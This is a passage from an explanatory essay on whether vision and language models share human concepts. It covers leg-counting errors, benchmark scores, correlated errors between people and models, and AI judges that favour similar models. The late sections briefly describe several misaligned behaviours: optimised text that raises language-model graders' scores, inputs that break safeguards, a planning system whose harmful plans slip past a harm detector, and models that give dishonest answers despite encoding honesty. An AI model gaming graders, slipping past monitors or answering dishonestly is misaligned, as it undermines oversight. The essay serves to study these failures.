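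Expectations can also come from the picture itself. The team drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. The grids were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

### People in a hurry

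People make the same mistake when they have little time. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people five altered and five unaltered animals each, for between 0.2 and 2 seconds:

| | Correct on altered animals | Gave the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 seconds | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| People, 0.5 seconds | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| People, 1 second | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| People, 2 seconds | 93.8% | 5.0% |
| Five models, average | 2.1% | 94.1% |

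Each row for people comes from only 16 to 28 participants. The participants also had an advantage, because after seeing one five-legged dog they could expect others, while the models received each picture separately. But this does not explain the whole gap. When the team first gave the models a labelled example of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 25%, and o4-mini's only from 0.2% to 1.8%.

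People and models make opposite errors on optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. They still look unequal to someone who has been told they are equal. Four of the five models were right on 73–92% of the classic illusions. When the team changed the drawings so that, for example, the circles really did differ in size, the same four models were right only 5–27% of the time. They mostly gave the textbook answer to both versions, which suggests that this answer, more than the drawing, determined what they reported.

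### Crossing lines and tangled paths

Expectation matters less when the picture contains only simple shapes. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked four leading models basic visual questions about drawings of lines, circles and squares. The models averaged 57% accuracy at counting how often two lines crossed, where guessing would give 33%. They correctly judged whether two circles overlapped 87% of the time, but correctly counted the circles in an overlapping group only 39% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 78% across all the tasks. The models did far better when the shapes were further apart, and some then came close to 100%. The team assumed that people would score 100% but did not test this.

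*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) also reports weaknesses, based on tests that clinicians use to find out which mental abilities a patient has lost.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models on 388 puzzles of the kind found in children's books and developmental tests, such as following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and counting stacked blocks. Most require a written answer instead of a choice from a list, which makes lucky guesses rare. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 20% behind six-year-olds in a pilot study. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, no model counted more than 20.5% of the block stacks correctly, while people got them all right.

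Six months later, most of this gap had gone, at least for models that could run computer code. The July figures below come from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, in a table published by ProPakistani:

| | BabyVision score |
|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 with Python, July 2026 | 90.5% |
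| GPT-5.6 Sol with Python, July 2026 | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 with Python, July 2026 | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Python, July 2026 | 81.2% |

The best models therefore now do well on elementary puzzles overall, though an overall score doesn't show whether they still fail a particular type. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, since Chen and colleagues made the benchmark public.

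The newest models still differ from one another on practical tasks. In Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 83.4% over five vision tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 74.7%, ranking 14th among 63 models. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, ran the tests itself.

It is less clear whether the newest models still expect four legs. Vo and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5 and Grok-4, and Asadi and colleagues ran their image-free tests only on models from 2025 or earlier. Higher scores on ordinary benchmarks can't show whether the newest models still do this, because prior knowledge helps on those benchmarks.

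### Encoder or language model?

When a model miscounts legs, its encoder may have lost the extra leg, or its language model may have failed to use what the encoder captured. To find out where such errors arise, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the encoders of two small open models. The classifiers were at least 99.47% accurate at telling whether circles overlapped and how often lines crossed.

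Vo and colleagues followed the information further through LLaVA-OneVision-S, using thousands of pictures of mammals with four or five legs, and drawings of four or five rectangles for comparison. Guessing gives 50%:

| | Legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Classifier after the projection | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100.0% |
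| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

Most of the information survives to the last layer but hardly affects the answer. For five-legged animals, the model almost always answered "four". Expectation cannot be the only obstacle, because the model also did poorly on rectangles, which have no usual number.

The result for rectangles is more secure than the one for legs. The image generator had edited the five-legged animals one extra time, and the classifier may have picked up traces of that editing instead of the extra leg. LLaVA-OneVision-S also has a tiny language model, so larger models may use the encoder's output better. In other cases the encoder does seem to be the problem, as with several cues that Gavrikov and colleagues could not bring out by prompting.

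The classifier had another advantage over the model, since it had learned from pictures in which five legs were common. For a model that expects them to be rare, "four" can be the better answer even when the encoder detects five. The rule for combining an expectation with evidence is

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence.

Suppose one puma picture in 1,000 shows five legs, and the encoder is right 95% of the time. It is then about 20 times as likely to detect five legs when they are there as when they are not. Detecting five legs therefore raises the odds from 1 in 999 to about 20 in 999, a probability of only 2%. If the encoder could look three times independently and detected five legs each time, the odds would rise about 8,000-fold and the probability would reach 89%. This may partly explain why people improve so much between 0.2 and 2 seconds. It also suggests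 that a model might improve if it could look again.

### Looking again

Many chat models can now run code while they answer, usually in Python. A model can use it to crop part of the picture, enlarge it and pass the result back through the encoder. The encoder then produces a new, more detailed representation, so what the model takes in changes, somewhat as a person's view changes when their eyes move. But a model can also write a program that traces one line through a tangle pixel by pixel and prints where it ends. This improves the model's score, although the encoder may represent the tangle no better than before.

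The BabyVision scores do not separate these two uses of code, and the July table has no BabyVision scores without Python for comparison. On MMMU-Pro, where the table gives scores with and without Python, Python added between 1.6 and 5.3 points. It could easily add more on BabyVision, where many puzzles suit a short program.

Giving o4-mini access to Python to re-examine Vo and colleagues' pictures raised its average accuracy only from 23% to 25%, partly because it used the tools for just 30% of the questions. When it used them on the pictures of animals, it still miscounted the legs 92% of the time. Tripling the width of the pictures raised the five models' average accuracy by only three points, so a lack of detail was not the main problem.

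Models trained to mark the position of each object did much better. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters, lists the coordinates of every leg it finds and gives the length of the list as its answer. It counted correctly for 74% of the altered animals. Another such model, Molmo-72B, was right 90% of the time when it marked the legs before answering. Telling models without this training to locate each leg first made no significant difference. The training does not help with every task, since Moondream got none of the patterned grids right.

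## What these findings mean for trusting a model's representations

Moondream counted the legs of most altered animals correctly but got every patterned grid wrong, so its success on one task was a poor guide to the other. People who trust a vision model because of its benchmark scores make the same kind of inference, from one task to others. Their argument has three steps:

1. The model matches or beats people on a benchmark.
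2. It could only have done so by using the concepts that people use.
3. It will therefore apply those concepts to new cases.

Step 1 is now true of some models on many benchmarks. Step 3 would follow from step 2, at least for cases that people can classify themselves. The argument fails at step 2, because a high score requires only features that predict the labels in the test. For example, the program that tells cats from dogs by the setting has such a feature but no concept of a cat.

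Step 2 usually works for people. Someone who can name 120 breeds of dog will not call television static a dog, so no examiner needs to check. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. A model that misunderstands them in other ways can answer every question correctly and still lack the concept. The paper found many such cases among language models, on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases.

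A high score suggests only that a model will probably be about as accurate on new pictures collected in the same way as the test pictures. That may be enough for sorting parts under a fixed camera in a factory, but accuracy can fall even when people try to collect new pictures in the same way. The best model in Shankar and colleagues' study lost about six points on ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to repeat ImageNet's collection procedure.

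### Three meanings of trust

Someone who trusts a model may expect it to be right, to fail where people would expect it to fail, or to use the concept its developers intended. A model can meet any of these expectations without meeting the others. If every cat in a town stays indoors and every dog stays outdoors, a program that tells them apart by setting will always be right in that town, even though it doesn't use the intended concept. A program that does use it will often be wrong if its camera is dirty.

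Developers need a representative sample of correctly labeled cases to measure how often a model is right. To find out whether it uses the intended concept, they need images, such as cue-conflict images or controversial stimuli, on which that concept and its likely substitutes lead to different answers.

Predictable failure matters when a person has to decide whether to step in. A driver who knows that a car's camera fails in fog can take over in fog. This works even if the car and the driver make different mistakes, so κ with people is only an indirect measure of predictability. A direct test asks people to predict the model's errors. Meding and colleagues' volunteers did this well, but only for pairs of one very easy picture and one very hard one.

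People's expectations are less reliable when they generalise from a few answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants saw whether a language model had answered one question correctly and judged how it would do on another. One participant said they changed their mind because the model "had a problem with an easy question". That reasoning makes sense for a person, but a model may fail at something easy and succeed at something hard. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI systems' performance relative to their own. They also expected a system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that those abilities were not.

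### When different errors are useful

A model that becomes much more accurate than people makes too few errors to keep making all of theirs. But a model could outscore a single person using only features that people use. In a study described below, single annotators were right about 82% of the time, and a majority vote of three was right 91% of the time. The vote removed individual slips without using any new features, and a model could do the same. Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy is bound to use features that people do not use, which is too strong if "superhuman" means better than one person.

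The argument is more convincing when a model beats the best people by a wide margin, as EVA-G did at recognising objects behind geometric shapes. To make such a model's errors more humanlike, a developer would have to make it miss objects it can recognise. That may be worthwhile for someone who wants a model of human vision, but it removes much of the benefit for someone who wants a second opinion on a medical scan.

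Suppose two readers each get 10% of scans wrong. If both have the error rate e, the share of scans that both get wrong is

both wrong = e² + κ × e × (1 − e).

For 1,000 scans, this gives:

| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 864 |
| Exactly one wrong | 180 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 64 |

The two readers miss the same 1% of the scans if κ is 0, and the same 6.4% if κ is 0.6. If the only possible answers are "healthy" and "ill", two readers who are both wrong give the same answer, so the hospital has no sign that the scan needs another look.

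However, readers who make different errors disagree more often, and someone has to settle those disagreements. If the hospital tosses a coin each time, it gets 10% of the scans wrong in both columns, the same as with one reader. The lower κ helps only if the hospital has some way to tell which reader is right.

### Teams of people and classifiers

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested such teams on CIFAR-10. They used three sets of answers from online annotators, who were right 81.9–82.8% of the time, and trained 13 classifiers on answers of this kind. The classifiers were right 84.5–90.0% of the time and tended to make the same mistakes as each other.

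When a classifier's confidence was 60% or less, the team used its partner's answer. The table shows the results for one standard classifier, which was right 85.0% of the time on its own. "Perfect choice" is the accuracy the team would have if it picked the right answer whenever either partner had it.

| Partner | Perfect choice | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Majority vote of three people | 97.1% | 93.2% |
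| Best choice of second classifier | 92.3% | 87.3% |

Pairing a classifier with a person who was right 82% of the time worked better than pairing it with a second classifier that was right 90% of the time. The accuracies imply a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of about 0.10 between the first classifier and the person, and about 0.56 between the two classifiers. Even the most accurate of the 13 classifiers improved from 90.0% to 92.7% with one person's help.

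Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to differences in perception, but carelessness by the annotators would produce much the same result. Three annotators voting were far more accurate than one, so many of the individual errors were probably slips, and slips rarely coincide with a machine's errors. The classifiers were also weaker than they could have been because they were trained on labels with many mistakes. Models trained on clean labels are so accurate on CIFAR-10 that such an annotator would add little. The team also chose the 60% cut-off by its accuracy on the test pictures, so the results in the last column may be slightly inflated.

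### Why the benefit is hard to obtain

In newer studies outside vision, choosing between human and model answers could also raise accuracy, but attempts to do so have mostly failed. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer by an AI system. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Always choosing the better of their two answers would have given 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, partners and confidence measure, each with several rules for choosing. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better partner alone.

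The potential gain may also be smaller on other tasks, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and the model, GPT-5-mini, was wrong on just 8.9% of items. The best rule for choosing between the two gained 0.4 points over the model alone. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, so a rule based on confidence could not identify its errors. Such a simple rule worked for the CIFAR-10 classifiers because their confidence closely tracked their accuracy.

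Showing people the model's answers can also remove the differences from the model that made their judgment useful. In Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Committees that saw three candidate answers from the model, in random order, were right on only 20.6% of those items. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, because the assisted committees did better on the items that Sonnet got right. This comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if people adopted the model's answers.

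*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's without noticing how much the two overlap, and so counts the shared part twice. If the AI is weak and the overlap is large, the person does worse with the AI's help than without it. If the AI is strong enough, it is more accurate alone than the two are together. The team is most accurate only when the AI's accuracy falls between these limits, and that range shrinks to nothing as the overlap becomes complete. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that a person is sure to gain from an AI's advice when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with their own. In Shi and colleagues' tasks, the correlation was positive, at 0.41.

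### Language models that make the same mistakes

As AI systems produce more work than people can check, developers increasingly use one language model to judge another. The judge may make the same mistakes as the model it checks, even if they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy, then used their agreement score to compare each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

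*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of the trend may come from faulty answer keys, because accurate models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Models that otherwise have little in common could also choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible.

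When one model judges another without an answer key, it marks a wrong answer correct if it makes the same mistake itself. Goel and colleagues used nine judges to assess 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

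Similarity also matters when a stronger model is trained on a weaker one's answers. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the stronger model improved more when the two made different mistakes. The researchers point out that these findings are correlations. To show that similarity causes the problems, someone would have to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

Using more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

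n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For ten judges this gives about 3.5, the paper's own estimate. At the same correlation, no number of extra judges could provide more information than about five independent ones.

People may remain useful as checkers even when they are less accurate than the models. In Shi and colleagues' study, someone who always picked the better of a person's answer and a model's would have been right on 78–79% of held-out items, compared with 74.9% when picking between two models' answers. In practice, it is hard to know which answer to pick.

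### Adversarial examples and AI alignment

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Just as a network's concept of a cat matches people's on photographs but not on static, an AI system's concept of acceptable behaviour might match people's in familiar situations but go wrong in others. Salvatore and colleagues add that alignment may be even harder than adversarial robustness, which researchers have failed to achieve in over a decade. Stanislav Fort, a co-author, had made a similar case in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024).

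Zack M. Davis (2024) is more hopeful about robustness in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The title refers to a 2018 exchange between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected the usual training methods to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, meaning special inputs on which it fails, and thought that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. Davis leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that pictures altered to change a robust network's answer also change people's answers.

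Davis also explains why a very low error rate may not be enough. In an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, a network learned to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. It made no mistakes on 10 million random test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place in most directions, so it misclassified some points on each sphere. Such errors hardly matter if the inputs are random, but they do if someone is searching for them.

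An AI system that plans is also searching. Suppose a harm detector approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If a system generates 10,000 harmful plans and keeps those that pass, about ten will get through, even if the system isn't trying to fool the detector.

One commenter on Davis's post objects that networks and human vision become more alike as networks grow, citing the high shape bias of ViT-22B. Shape bias is a weak basis for this claim, since ViT-22B's errors were no more humanlike than those of a CLIP model with a much lower shape bias. Another commenter suggests that a network resembles one region of the brain more than a whole person, so comparing it with a person's considered answers understates the similarity. But even people who saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds tended to make different errors from networks.

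A third objection is that adversarial training corrects particular errors without fixing their underlying cause. Developers must specify which changes an attacker may make and the correct answer after each one. They can assume that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if no pixel changes by more than 3%, but they have no similar rule for deciding whether an altered plan is still good for people.

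Results since 2018 support parts of both positions. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points, partly because of larger networks and more data, as Christiano expected. But reaching even 90% is estimated to require prohibitive resources, and robust networks still disagree with people about images that differ more from the training photographs. Developers can make a network more robust to changes they have defined in advance, but there is not yet evidence that training can remove errors nobody has thought to define.

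### From cats to honesty

Some of these lessons apply beyond images. If two concepts give the same answers on every training example, a high score cannot show which one a model learned. For example, when people rate a language model's answers for honesty, "true" and "convincing to the raters" produce the same ratings as long as the raters know the facts, and can differ only when the raters do not. The arithmetic of shared errors and the effect of searching for mistakes also apply to text.

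Language models provide direct evidence too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes nonsensical inputs that make AI systems' safeguards fail, although people would recognise the inputs as nonsense. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which optimised text made language models used as graders give better grades.

Other parts of the comparison are only an analogy. We can't infer the size of a network's errors about honesty from the number of dimensions in its "cat" set. Text also lacks the natural measure of small changes that pictures have, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. People nearly always agree on whether a clear photograph shows a cat, but they disagree about harm in ways that more careful measurement would not resolve. In such cases, developers have to decide whose judgement the model should match.

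A language model can also represent a concept without acting on it. LLaVA-OneVision-S encoded the fifth leg but still answered "four". Similarly, a model might accurately represent the difference between honest and dishonest answers and still give a dishonest one. Finding a humanlike representation of honesty would therefore not be enough to show that a model is honest.

### What a claim of aligned representations should report

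A claim that a model's representations are 60% aligned with human perception means little without the task, the instructions that people received and the noise ceiling. On the THINGS similarity judgements, 60% is close to the ceiling of 67%. On triplets with two pictures from one category and one from another, it would be a poor result, because people agree with the majority 89% of the time. The people and the model should see the same images, and several people should judge each one, so that researchers can compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

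The company should also give a confidence interval for κ. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a model with a κ of 0.35 is really more humanlike than one with 0.30. Klein and colleagues provide a test for whether a measured κ could be due to chance. It simulates pairs of observers with similar accuracies but unrelated errors and counts how often their κ is at least as high as the measured one.

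A report that claims a model and people make the same errors should include both accuracies and the highest κ those accuracies allow. It is better to choose images on which the model and people are about equally accurate and both make enough errors to compare. Blurring or otherwise degrading the model's input can equalise the accuracies, but the result then applies to the model with degraded input, and the company should say so.

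Ordinary photographs cannot separate the effects of features that usually occur together, so the test also needs images of a kind the model did not train on. The distortions that Li and colleagues designed are a good source, though a fuller test would need several people's answers to each image. Once developers train on such images, they no longer serve this purpose, so each new claim should be tested on some that the developers have not seen.

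Finally, someone should search for images on which the model and people disagree. The report should state how the search worked, how long it ran and what limits it set, because a weak search that finds nothing is poor evidence of agreement. If the search works by making two models disagree, the fairest scores come from models that played no part in it, as in Reznik and colleagues' experiment. The company should also publish the model's answer to every image, as Goel and colleagues ask of developers in general, so researchers can compare its mistakes with those of people and other models.
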